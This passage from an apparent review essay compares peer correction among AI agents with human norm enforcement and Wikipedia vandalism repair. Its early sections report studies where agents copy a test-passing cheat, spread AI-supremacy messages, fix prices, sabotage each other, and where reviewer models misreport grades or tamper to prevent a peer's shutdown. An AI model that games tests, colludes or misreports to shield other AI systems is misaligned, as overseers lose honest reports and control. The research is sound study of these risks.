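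The audit notice in Vaid's experiment also said that the cheater had been penalised, yet 68% of agents copied the cheat. One likely difference is that Vaid's agents could see a working method for passing a test they could not pass honestly, whereas the purchasing assistants could comply by choosing a different supplier.

Asking agents to double-check their choice also helped. Many that had broken the regulation switched to a certified supplier, while those that had followed it mostly stuck to it. A peer could make the same request, though Okamoto and colleagues tested only requests from users.

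### Ideas that agents pass on

Agents can also pass on beliefs and goals. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that lead an agent to adopt an idea and then recruit other agents to it. The researchers had a language model write and rewrite candidate messages, and kept those that spread best. Some promoted harmless causes such as whale welfare, while others promoted AI supremacy over people or called for destructive actions.

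In teams of six coding agents, the harmful ideas generally spread less than the harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model could be persuaded to support AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted it. Models that resisted one message did not necessarily resist others. In a separate experiment, in which agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku to messages that called for a specific action.

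In these paired meetings, the researchers stopped the spread almost completely by adding a one-paragraph warning to the agent's standing instructions that described ideas of this kind. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop new messages that would overcome it. Warned agents also often persuaded the carrier to remove the idea from its own instructions. In those cases, peer correction succeeded at every step, from noticing the problem to repairing it, although the operator's warning prompted it.

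In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) takes the study as evidence that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, but suggests that the realistic spread of ideas among agents may be hard to simulate, because ideas that arise during real work may be more persuasive than ones a model invents for an experiment. In a real intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

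Some agents in the study also behaved in ways closer to collusion. In trials with harmful ideas, Gemini agents commonly discussed converting or shutting out teammates that had not joined them. Agents that had started without the idea also discussed this among themselves. They did more than copy, since they put a group cause above their assigned work and turned against those that resisted. But the researchers had instructed the first agent to spread the idea, so the trials are weak evidence of how often such groups would form unprompted. The agents' most serious action occurred in 1 of 20 trials and caused no real harm.

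### Organisations that ignored their objectors

A group can also behave worse than its members even when nobody has planted a bad idea or a cheat. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for clients whose goals invited misconduct, such as raising a bank's profits from loans. These scenarios came from cases in which American regulators had penalised companies. In two more tasks, they built software that could cut costs by missing cases of sepsis, or gain readers by recommending false news.

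With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals against principles from the document Anthropic uses to describe how Claude should behave. People also rated 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing their source, and gave the organisations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. This experiment is closer to a test of harmful content than the programming experiments are, since many of the plans would have hurt people if a company had carried them out.

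Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. The rest seems to come from how the organisations divided and reviewed the work. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended not to consider them. When an agent did object, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. The final author therefore heard mostly from agents that had not objected.

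Review did not make up for this. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent working on the news software proposed an evaluation strategy that favoured false stories. The agent it asked for approval had built a more balanced system but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

A simple explanation for the gap is that each agent concentrated on its own assignment and treated objections as somebody else's concern. Identical reasoning cannot fully explain the gap, because the same model behaved better when it worked alone. Collusion is also a poor description. Although the agents cut out their critics, they were pursuing the client's goal, and nothing suggests that they wanted to protect each other. In terms of the four steps of correction, some agents noticed the harm and spoke up, but the organisation did not take their objections into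 account.

With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the organisations' ethics penalty relative to single agents shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task, both the single agents and the organisations became more careful, but the penalty stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no penalty, in GPT-4.1's case partly because its single agents also scored low. Better models can make organisations safer, but an operator can't tell whether they have without testing the organisation itself.

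### Sellers that agreed on prices

Collusion is easiest to recognise when agents profit from it. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game in which all paid the same amount for the goods they sold and each tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers in such games prefer the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost.

When the selling agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would hurt all of them, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The agreement raised each agent's profits at the buyers' expense, so no seller had a reason to object.

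The agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list, without any private channel. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it's harder to classify. Suppose n sellers equally split a total profit of P each round by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the rest earns at most about P once, then roughly nothing if the others cut their prices to cost. If all the sellers keep prices high for T rounds, each earns TP/n, which is more than P once T exceeds n. A seller that expects to keep trading can therefore decide to match high prices without any agreement, and copies of one model are likely to reach this conclusion together.

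Ordinary competition would also produce matching prices among sellers with equal costs, so the level of the prices matters more than their similarity. Anthropic does not report that level for the version without a channel. Mixing models from different companies and hiding the public price list in some games would also help. If copies of one model still chose the same high prices without seeing each other's, identical reasoning would be enough to explain the match. If the prices diverged, the agents must have been using the list to coordinate.

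Anthropic's other experiments show that copies of a model can make the same choices independently. In one, 18 of 30 agents separately chose the same name for their branch of a software project. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which reduced their own rewards. Agents that reason alike can therefore fix prices together or stop cooperating, depending on the game.

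Sharing a model also does not make agents loyal to each other. Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about the conflict. They soon began to sabotage each other. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many runs that ended in a truce, agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

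Training can make collusion more or less likely. In a simulated business competition, Claude agents lied to others and formed illegal cartels. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training the model to withstand hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. Training agents to resist exploitation may therefore also make them more willing to exploit others.

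### Reviewers that protected a colleague

A reviewer may also be lenient with another agent because a bad report would have serious consequences for that agent. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes resist shutting down another model, especially one they have worked well with. *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) describes an independent replication with five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In several tests, one agent had to grade another whose work was designed to fail, and a failing grade would lead to the graded agent's shutdown. Some models misreported or tampered and others openly refused, as in the shutdown experiments described in the first section.

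The replication confirmed the direction of most results but not their size. GPT-5.2 and Haiku came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini differed by more than 20. When the original researchers retested Gemini with their unchanged set-up, their results had changed too, possibly because Google had updated the model.

The replicators also ran the experiment with a human employee, who would lose their job after a bad review, in place of the AI peer. In the four models they tested, protection did not differ significantly between the person and the AI. If models were loyal to other AI systems as a group, they should have protected the AI more. The result suggests a more general leniency towards a colleague in trouble. Yang (2026), in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, presents protection of peers as a follow-on from earlier findings that models try to protect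 themselves.

Imitation and identical reasoning are also poor explanations, because reviewers protected agents that had not asked for help and gave more protection to colleagues with a good record. A shared blind spot is unlikely too, at least for Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the transcripts in which that model misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and then justified what it did.

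A lenient reviewer lets bad work pass whatever its motive, but the remedy depends on the motive. If an AI reviewer is lenient out of sympathy that extends to people as well, replacing it with one from another company would do little. It may help more to hide the author's identity and past record from the reviewer, and to let someone else decide the consequences of a bad grade.

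## Experiments in which people enforce norms on each other

People can be lenient with colleagues too, partly because confronting someone takes time and can make an enemy. Yet strangers often confront each other even when it leaves them worse off. This is a form of norm enforcement, in which members of a group uphold its rules by reproving, punishing or removing those who break them. Economists have studied it mainly with a game about money, which measures breaches of a fairness norm, not harmful content. A few later experiments on social media measured racist abuse and false news directly.

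### One round of the public goods game

Four players each receive 20 tokens, which are worth real money. Each decides, without seeing the others' choices, how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, whoever put it in. A token therefore returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it up:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

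Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth, a free rider, contributes nothing. The project pays 24 tokens to each player, so the contributors end with 24 and the free rider with 44. A player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do.

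In the version used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), players then see what the others contributed and can pay one token to take three away from another player. If one contributor pays 4 tokens to cancel the free rider's gain of 12, she ends the round with 20, the free rider with 32 and the other two contributors with 24 each.

If the free rider then contributes everything in the next round, all three contributors earn 8 more. The punisher paid 4 for this, and the other two paid nothing. Punishment is therefore a public good too, and each contributor would rather leave it to somebody else. Economists call this second-order free riding. If the group splits up after the round, the punisher gets nothing back. Purely selfish players would never punish, and free riders who knew this would have no punishment to fear.

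### What punishment did to contributions

Fehr and Gächter tested this prediction in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999; journal version 2000). They had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while the software reshuffled the others every round. Each punishment point removed 10% of what the target had earned in the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Players could not see who had punished them or track anyone's record from round to round.

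The table shows average contributions out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed everything, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, so much of the effect came from the threat of punishment.

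The players mostly punished in proportion to the offence. In fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Punishment also led low contributors in fixed groups to give more in the next round in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

People punished even when they could not benefit from it. Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which players knew they would never meet the same person twice. The players still punished low contributors about as heavily as before, including in the final round. In a later experiment of the same kind, published in 2002, more than 80% of the players punished somebody at least once. People are tempted to leave the punishing to others (second-order free riding), but enough of them punish in these small groups to keep contributions up.

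Fehr and Gächter think the reason is anger. They asked 33 people who had not played to imagine meeting a free rider who had contributed 2 while the rest contributed 14 to 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, and it fell to 4 if the others had contributed only 3 to 7. When people imagined being the free rider, they expected even more anger from the others (a median of 7). This expectation would help explain why contributions rose before anybody had punished anyone, although answers about imaginary meetings are fairly weak evidence of what motivated the actual players.

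In round one, groups earned roughly 40% less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups were better off with punishment from round four, but reshuffled groups weren't until round nine. When researchers later extended the game to 50 rounds, players rarely had to punish in the second half and contributions stayed high, so the threat of punishment cost little to maintain once players had paid to establish it.

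### People who punish the wrong person

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table gives average contributions for six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
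| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, in some of them only weakly, and had no significant effect in the other five. The cities differed little in how harshly people punished free riders, but a great deal in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, in which a player punishes somebody who contributed as much as the punisher or more. In some cities players hardly ever did this, while in others they punished generous players as harshly as free riders. People contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

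Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but they had good reason to suspect high contributors. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some players wanted to do better than everyone else, resented people who made them look bad, or disliked anyone who behaved differently from the group.

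Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak and where more people thought that tax evasion or fare dodging could be justified. Because the study compared students from one or two cities per country, it can't show which causes which. Herrmann and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that informal punishment and courts support each other. Peer punishment may work best where people already trust a formal authority, even though it might seem least necessary there.

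Honest mistakes also do harm. When experimenters sometimes recorded a contribution as a refusal to contribute, players punished too readily, many innocent people were penalised, and punishment did less to support cooperation. A group of agents that lets any member penalise any other would face both problems, since a compromised or mistaken agent would have the same power to penalise as a sound one.

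### When the punished can strike back

In Fehr and Gächter's game, players could not retaliate directly against those who punished them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return.

In fixed groups, players contributed an average of 8.4 tokens when retaliation was possible, compared with 3.5 without punishment and 14.8 in a control session where players could punish but not retaliate. By the last round, contributions in the groups that allowed retaliation had fallen to about 3 tokens. Players retaliated against 30% of the punishments they received, and about two fifths of those retaliations were harsher than the original punishment.

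The cooperators in these groups punished less often than Fehr and Gächter's players had, but no less severely. Only 30% of the people punished contributed more in the next round, compared with 89% in the earlier study. In one group, three members gave all 20 tokens in most rounds but eventually stopped because a fourth never gave more than 13. In another, one player handed out 77 punishment points without raising the others' contributions.

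These figures come from an early draft of the work and cover only six fixed groups and three control groups. The published version, Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, also concluded that cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they would have with no punishment.

Playing for longer doesn't seem to make peer punishment profitable when people can take revenge. Earlier work had suggested that punishment raises earnings over a long horizon if nobody can retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis ran the game for 30 rounds with few limits on who could punish whom. When they allowed revenge, groups with punishment did not reliably earn more than groups without it.

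Kamei (2025) compared individuals with teams of three that discussed each decision. Punishment had only modest effects in both cases, though discussion might have been expected to cool tempers. The teams' conversations showed that they punished mainly out of emotion over low contributions, and retaliated mainly out of emotion over being punished.

Talking to the other players helps more. Andrighetto and colleagues found that contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. Players kept the same identification numbers throughout, so the others could recognise who had made a promise or a threat. The result is hopeful for agents, which can nearly always exchange messages, but the hiring groups in Anthropic's experiments could also talk freely and still failed to share what they knew.

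### People with nothing at stake

Experiments with uninvolved third parties are a closer comparison to peer correction among agents than the public goods game is. A player in that game punishes somebody who has cost her money, whereas a reviewer who reads a harmful message meant for a stranger has lost nothing.

In one experiment, 66 students in Zurich played in groups of three. The first player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to the second, who had none. The third had 50 points and could deduct three points from the first player for each point they spent. About 60% of the third players spent points to punish a first player who gave away less than half, and they deducted more the less the first player gave.

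Even so, players earned more by being selfish. A player who gave nothing lost an average of 42 points to punishment and kept 58, compared with 50 for an even split. The players with no points expected slightly more punishment on their behalf than outsiders imposed, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the same researchers let the injured players do the punishing, those players punished much more strongly than outsiders did.

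Third parties also seem to consider what the victim did. In a game where two players could each cooperate or exploit the other, third parties punished an exploiter 46% of the time if the other player had cooperated, but 21% of the time if both had tried to exploit each other.

In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) report that third parties, too, became much less willing to punish selfish behaviour when the target could retaliate. Yet people did not behave more selfishly. Potential offenders may have overestimated their risk of being punished. If so, the threat would deter them only until they learned how unlikely punishment was.

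### Going along with the group

People also fail to enforce norms because they follow the majority. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The others in the group were actors who all gave the same wrong answer on most trials. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake, but students who had just heard the actors' wrong answer repeated it about 37% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the students never went along with the actors' wrong answers.

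When Asch had one actor give the right answer, errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Students also became much more independent when an actor disagreed with the majority but gave a wrong answer. A dissenter may therefore help by breaking the unanimity, apart from any information they provide. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the line test in Switzerland and still found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid people for right answers.

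Students in Asch's experiments only had to give their own answers. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) found that people who give in to a group may also criticise those who don't. Participants who had conformed under pressure to a group's opinion of several wines, or of an academic text, then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed. In a further experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign that the critic truly held the group's view, which may explain why conformers criticise dissenters.

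This weakens the case for counting objections as evidence that a group has sound norms. A forum full of rebukes may contain few people who believe in the norms they are enforcing, and each rebuke adds to the pressure on the rest. Finding out would require asking people privately, much like comparing how agents judge alone and in a group.

### Lying together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, tested collusion with a die-rolling game. One player privately rolls a die and reports the number. A partner sees the report, rolls privately and reports too. If the two numbers match, both players earn that number in euros, and otherwise they earn nothing. The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, whereas honest pairs would match one time in six.

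People who rolled and reported both numbers alone also lied, but they reported about a third fewer matches than pairs did. Some people lied even when only their partner could benefit. Matches in that version were half as common as in the main version, but still far more common than honest reporting would produce. A meta-analysis by Leib and colleagues (2021), covering more than 10,000 participants, confirmed that people working together tend to lie when they benefit from it.

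The second player in this game is in a reviewer's position. She sees a suspicious run of sixes and could answer honestly, which would cost both players money. The reviewers in the previous section that inflated a colleague's grade faced a similar choice, but they earned nothing by inflating it. Paying the two players separately should weaken the temptation to lie, but players also lied when only their partner benefited, which suggests that some temptation would remain.

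### Rebukes on social media

In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, Munger (2017) tested on Twitter whether a few words from a stranger change what people post, which these laboratory games cannot show. He found white men who had used a racist slur to harass somebody, and replied from accounts he controlled, reminding them that their words hurt real people. Each account appeared to belong to a white man or a black man, and had many followers or few.

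Only the rebuke from a white man with many followers significantly reduced use of the slur. The experiment included fewer than 250 men, so the differences between the four kinds of account are uncertain. But all four sent the same message, so the result suggests that people respond to who corrects them as well as to what the correction says.

Hangartner and colleagues (2021) varied the message instead. They studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic hate speech. Some received a reply that appealed to empathy with the people targeted, used humour, or warned that family and colleagues might see the post. The appeals to empathy led users to delete more of their hateful posts (an effect of 0.2 standard deviations) and to write fewer over the next four weeks (0.1 standard deviations). Neither humour nor warnings had a consistent effect.

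An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small, and most of the users presumably went on much as before. A reply takes almost no effort, though, so it may still be worth sending. The warnings had much less effect than the threat of punishment had in the laboratory, probably because the laboratory players knew the others could take their money, while the users faced only a stranger's remark about what their family might think.

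Corrections can also backfire. Mosleh and colleagues (2021) replied politely to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, and linked to a fact-checking site. Over the next day, these users retweeted lower-quality and more partisan news, and their retweets contained more toxic language. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly. These results don't contradict those of the other two experiments, which dealt with racist abuse rather than false claims. Public correction may have drawn people's attention to the argument and away from accuracy.

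The researchers in these experiments wrote the replies and decided who received them, so the results don't show what would happen if ordinary users did the correcting. The researchers also measured effects only on the person corrected. A rebuke that has no effect on that person might still influence others who read it, just as stating the forum's rules in advance influenced newcomers in an experiment on Reddit's r/science.

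### Which of these motives agents have

People have to give up money, time or goodwill to enforce a norm. Agents have no money of their own to lose, and the operator pays for the extra computation. This should reduce second-order free riding, in which players leave punishment to others. But an agent usually has a task to finish, and objecting can interfere with it. In the organisations that Shen and colleagues tested, agents with narrow jobs tended to leave ethical concerns to others. The outcome looks the same as free riding, even if no agent calculated that it would be better off staying silent. An operator can deal with this more easily than a society can, by assigning an agent to raise objections.

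Retaliation among people has a partial counterpart among language model agents. Shen and colleagues' agents stopped writing to peers that had objected, and copies of Claude with conflicting assignments sabotaged each other's work. Those experiments did not show that agents keep quiet because they expect such treatment. To test this, an experimenter could give agents the same breach to report, tell half of them that the offender can remove them from the project, and compare how many in each group report it. Hiding the reporter's name would be a simple precaution, although the human players in Herrmann and colleagues' experiments took revenge without knowing whom to blame.

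Agents respond to the reputations of others. Reviewers were more lenient with colleagues that had a good record, and models abandoned right answers in deference to a supposed senior reviewer, much as Munger's harassers responded only to a white man with many followers. It is less clear whether an agent protects its own reputation. An agent that starts each conversation without memory has no reputation to protect unless the software keeps a record and shows it to the agent.

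Anger is the motive with the weakest case. It makes people punish others even when it leaves them worse off, but it also drives much of the retaliation. An agent without anger might therefore enforce norms better, or it might not enforce them at all. Models can write angry messages because they learned from people who do, but they may still have nothing that would push them to object without being instructed to. Claude Opus 5.5 reliably reported Vaid's faulty test, which suggests that training can produce the behaviour without anger. However, it was reporting a fault in its own task, not confronting a teammate.

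The evidence that sanctions deter agents is better, but uneven. News of another company's fine made one purchasing assistant far more likely to comply, but most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat despite news of a penalty. None of these agents could lose anything that would matter to them later. The purchasing assistant may have been protecting its employer, or just following the prompt's emphasis. Fehr and Gächter's players raised their contributions because they expected punishment to cost them money, and no one has shown that agents have a comparable stake in avoiding punishment.

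## How Wikipedia's volunteers find and remove bad edits

Punishment matters less on Wikipedia than in the public goods game. Anyone who sees a bad edit can usually undo it in seconds, whether or not its author fears a penalty. This makes Wikipedia a useful comparison for agents. Its volunteers deal with both false statements and harmful content, such as abuse and hate speech, though most studies count both as damage.

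### The path of one bad edit

Suppose somebody edits a living actor's article to say that she has died. Wikipedia publishes most edits before reviewing them, so readers see the change at once. The table shows what can happen next on the English Wikipedia.

| Step | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The edit appears on a public page of recent changes | Software lists it, and anyone can read the list |
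| Scoring | Software estimates how likely the edit is to be damaging | Software |
| Bot | A program undoes the most obvious vandalism | Programs that the community has approved |
| Patrol | Volunteers look through recent or suspicious edits | Any editor, though some tools require experience |
| Watchlist | People who follow the article see that it has changed | Any editor with an account |
| Revert | Someone restores an earlier version | Almost anyone who can edit the page |
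| Warning | The author receives a message | Any editor |
| Block | The author can no longer edit | Administrators only |
| Appeal | The blocked person asks for a review | Another administrator decides |

By 2012 the busiest of the bots, ClueBot NG, was undoing more than 40,000 edits a month, typically within five seconds. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that it caught only the most egregious vandalism. A well-written sentence about the actor's death might get past it, and a person would then have to notice it. A program called Huggle shows volunteers a queue of suspicious edits, which they can accept or reject with one click. Another, Twinkle, lets an editor undo someone's latest changes and send a ready-made warning.

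Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article, so an editor can revert a bad edit by restoring the last good version. Unlike Doug, which could only comment on Mira's actions, a Wikipedia editor can object to an edit and undo it in one step, without the author's agreement. The author can restore the bad text, but editors who revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours risk a block. Wikipedia usually advises editors to discuss the disagreement on the article's public talk page after the first revert.

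Editors comment on their peers' work through warnings and talk-page arguments, and any editor can revert an edit. Only administrators can block an editor or decide an appeal. Software did much of the work of reporting vandals to administrators. Around 2010, bots made about half of all edits to the page for these reports, and people using semi-automated tools made another 30%.

### What readers see before the repair

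In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues estimated how often readers open a damaged page. They searched four years of edits, up to October 2006, for reverts whose comments mentioned vandalism or showed that a repair tool had been used. They counted a version as damaged if one of these reverts removed it, then used traffic records to estimate how many people had viewed each damaged version.

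About 5% of all versions were damaged, but only 0.37% of page views showed a damaged one. Volunteers and bots repaired 42% of incidents within one estimated view and about 70% within ten. However, 11% of incidents lasted more than 100 views, including 1,260 that lasted more than 10,000. The average incident was viewed about 90 times (188 million damaged views divided by 2.1 million incidents), so a minority of slow repairs accounted for most views of damaged versions.

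The share of page views that showed damage rose exponentially until June 2006, when bots that revert vandalism came into wide use. Priedhorsky and colleagues suspect that the bots stopped the rise. By October 2006, the share was about one in 150.

These figures probably understate the damage. When people checked a sample of reverted versions, the automatic method had found 62% of the damaged ones, but 23% of the versions it labelled as damaged were fine. It also missed any damage that nobody had repaired by the end of the study.

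Three judges sorted 308 incidents by type, allowing more than one type for each, and labelled 53% as nonsense, 28% as offensive and 20% as misinformation. Offensive text is the closest of these to harmful content, and software can catch some of it by looking for obscenities. Misinformation was harder to identify, even for the judges. All three agreed on only 22% of the incidents that at least one of them called misinformation, compared with 74% for the deletion of a whole article. People usually open an article because they don't know the subject, so they would struggle to spot a false date.

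Readers can also notice damage and leave it alone. In early 2006, somebody deleted all the text in the article "Message". It stayed blank for 35 hours and was viewed about 120,000 times. Most of those readers must have seen that something was wrong, but possibly none of them was an editor. The article was popular but changed only about once every 19 days. Across Wikipedia, the researchers found essentially no correlation between how often people read a page and how often they edit it, so a large audience doesn't ensure that errors get corrected.

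Some repairs were incomplete. A vandal replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin with a story about a college student. The next day someone deleted the story but did not restore the introduction, which stayed missing for about three months while other people edited the page. Editors who see that a colleague has dealt with a problem may not check whether the repair worked.

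Priedhorsky and colleagues suggested having someone review every edit within seconds. At 280,000 edits a day and 30 seconds per edit, reviewing every edit once would take 28,000 volunteers working five minutes a day each. Bots made part of this work unnecessary, and language model agents could presumably read every edit.

Human volunteers remained important as a second layer of defence. ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that edits took almost twice as long to revert during these breakdowns. People and other bots reverted a smaller share of edits while ClueBot NG was down, but they eventually caught up. Readers were therefore exposed to more vandalism, but most of the damage did not become permanent. But ClueBot NG mainly caught vandalism that people would also recognise, so the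 breakdowns reveal little about subtler damage that both might miss.

### Hoaxes that survived

In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied 21,218 hoax articles about people, events or things that their writers had made up. Since 2007, trusted volunteers have checked new articles in a process called patrol. They reached 80% within an hour and 95% within a day. If an article looked like a hoax, they flagged it, and editors discussed whether to delete it.

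Volunteers flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, but took a month to reach 96%. About one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of surviving at least another month and an 18% chance of surviving at least another year. Volunteers had already caught the easy cases, and nobody had any particular reason to look at the rest again.

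Most of the surviving hoaxes attracted few readers, but 24 hoaxes received more than 10,000 views each. One, about an invented war called the "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years. Editors award that status after a review, so peer review made the hoax more credible. The study included only hoaxes that somebody eventually found, so the true survival rate must be higher if any remain undetected.

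Kumar and colleagues also tested what makes a hoax convincing. They paired 64 hoaxes that had survived for some time with genuine articles of similar length and appearance, and asked paid online workers to identify the hoax in each pair without searching the web. The workers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoaxes in the test were longer on average. A software classifier was right 86% of the time on the same pairs.

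The classifier did well because it had information the workers lacked about what else the author had edited, how often other articles had mentioned the subject before the new article existed, and how the article's links connected to each other. When the researchers restricted it to the article's appearance, its accuracy fell to 47%, no better than guessing. The workers might also have done better with the extra information, which Wikipedia's patrollers can look up.

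This suggests that having a second checker look up where the claims came from would work better than mixing models from different companies, which did little to reduce false agreement. Looking up the sources gives the checker a chance to catch a mistake that it would often repeat if it read only the same polished report as the first. In the AI Village, for example, opening the file would have shown the agents that it contained no contact list.

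### Text written by language models

Language models make a convincing hoax much easier to produce. They can write long, well-formatted articles full of links and references, so the signs that workers in Kumar and colleagues' study relied on are even less useful than before. Checking the references still takes a person's time.

In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's volunteers agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual discussion if it was clearly a language model's output that no person had properly reviewed. The rule relies on signs that a careful author would have removed, such as a sentence addressed to the person who wrote the prompt or a reference to a book that does not exist. In November 2025 the volunteers adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they prohibited using the models to generate or rewrite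 article text, with limited exceptions for copyediting one's own writing and for translation.

There is little direct evidence of how well volunteers enforce these rules. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran detection software on new English articles from August 2024 and flagged about 5% of them. They had set the software to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, so most of the 5% were probably machine-written. But the study did not test whether volunteers could recognise such text.

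People who often use language models for writing can be very good at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked such people to judge 300 articles, half of them machine-written, and a majority vote of five was wrong about only one article. Wikipedia's regular patrollers may have similar experience, but Wikipedia can rarely spare five of them for each article, and newer models may leave fewer signs of machine writing.

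Recognising that a model wrote a text is a different task from checking whether the text is true or harmful. A ban on model-written text lets a reviewer reject an article without checking every claim. This saves time but removes some accurate articles. Accusing a person who merely writes like a language model could also drive away a useful volunteer. Under the March 2026 guideline, stylistic signs alone are therefore not enough to justify sanctions.

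### Good newcomers who left

Wikipedia lost many newcomers to overly strict correction, according to Halfaker and colleagues. The number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. To test whether this was because later newcomers were worse, the researchers had volunteers rate the first edits of a sample of newcomers from each half-year, without knowing when the edits were made. About 80% of those who joined in early 2006 were at least trying to contribute, and that share then stayed roughly constant.

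Their reception changed between early 2006 and early 2007. The share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Each half-year's sample included only about 80 well-meaning newcomers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but newcomer retention also stayed below its earlier level in later years.

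Newcomers whose work was reverted or deleted were less likely to stay, even after the researchers accounted for the year they joined and how much they had edited. Reverts made with an automated tool seemed to discourage them more, though the estimate was very imprecise for well-meaning newcomers. The study can't prove that reverts caused people to leave, because those whose edits were reverted may have been less suited to Wikipedia in other ways.

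The tools also affected how often editors replied to newcomers who objected to a revert. When a newcomer took a reverted edit to the talk page, as Wikipedia advises, editors who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Those using Twinkle replied 53% of the time on average, and those using Huggle only 7%. Huggle let users reject an edit with one click, but it didn't make explaining the decision any faster. Bots never replied, although 918 newcomers tried to start a discussion with one.

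On Wikipedia, a false alarm can therefore drive away a future reviewer as well as block good work. Agents don't resign, but their users can stop contributing or switch off a reviewer that rejects their work without explanation. The trained feedback agent in Zhang and colleagues' experiments is a better model for these cases than a one-click rejection because it gave the author specific advice.

### How administrators captured the Croatian Wikipedia

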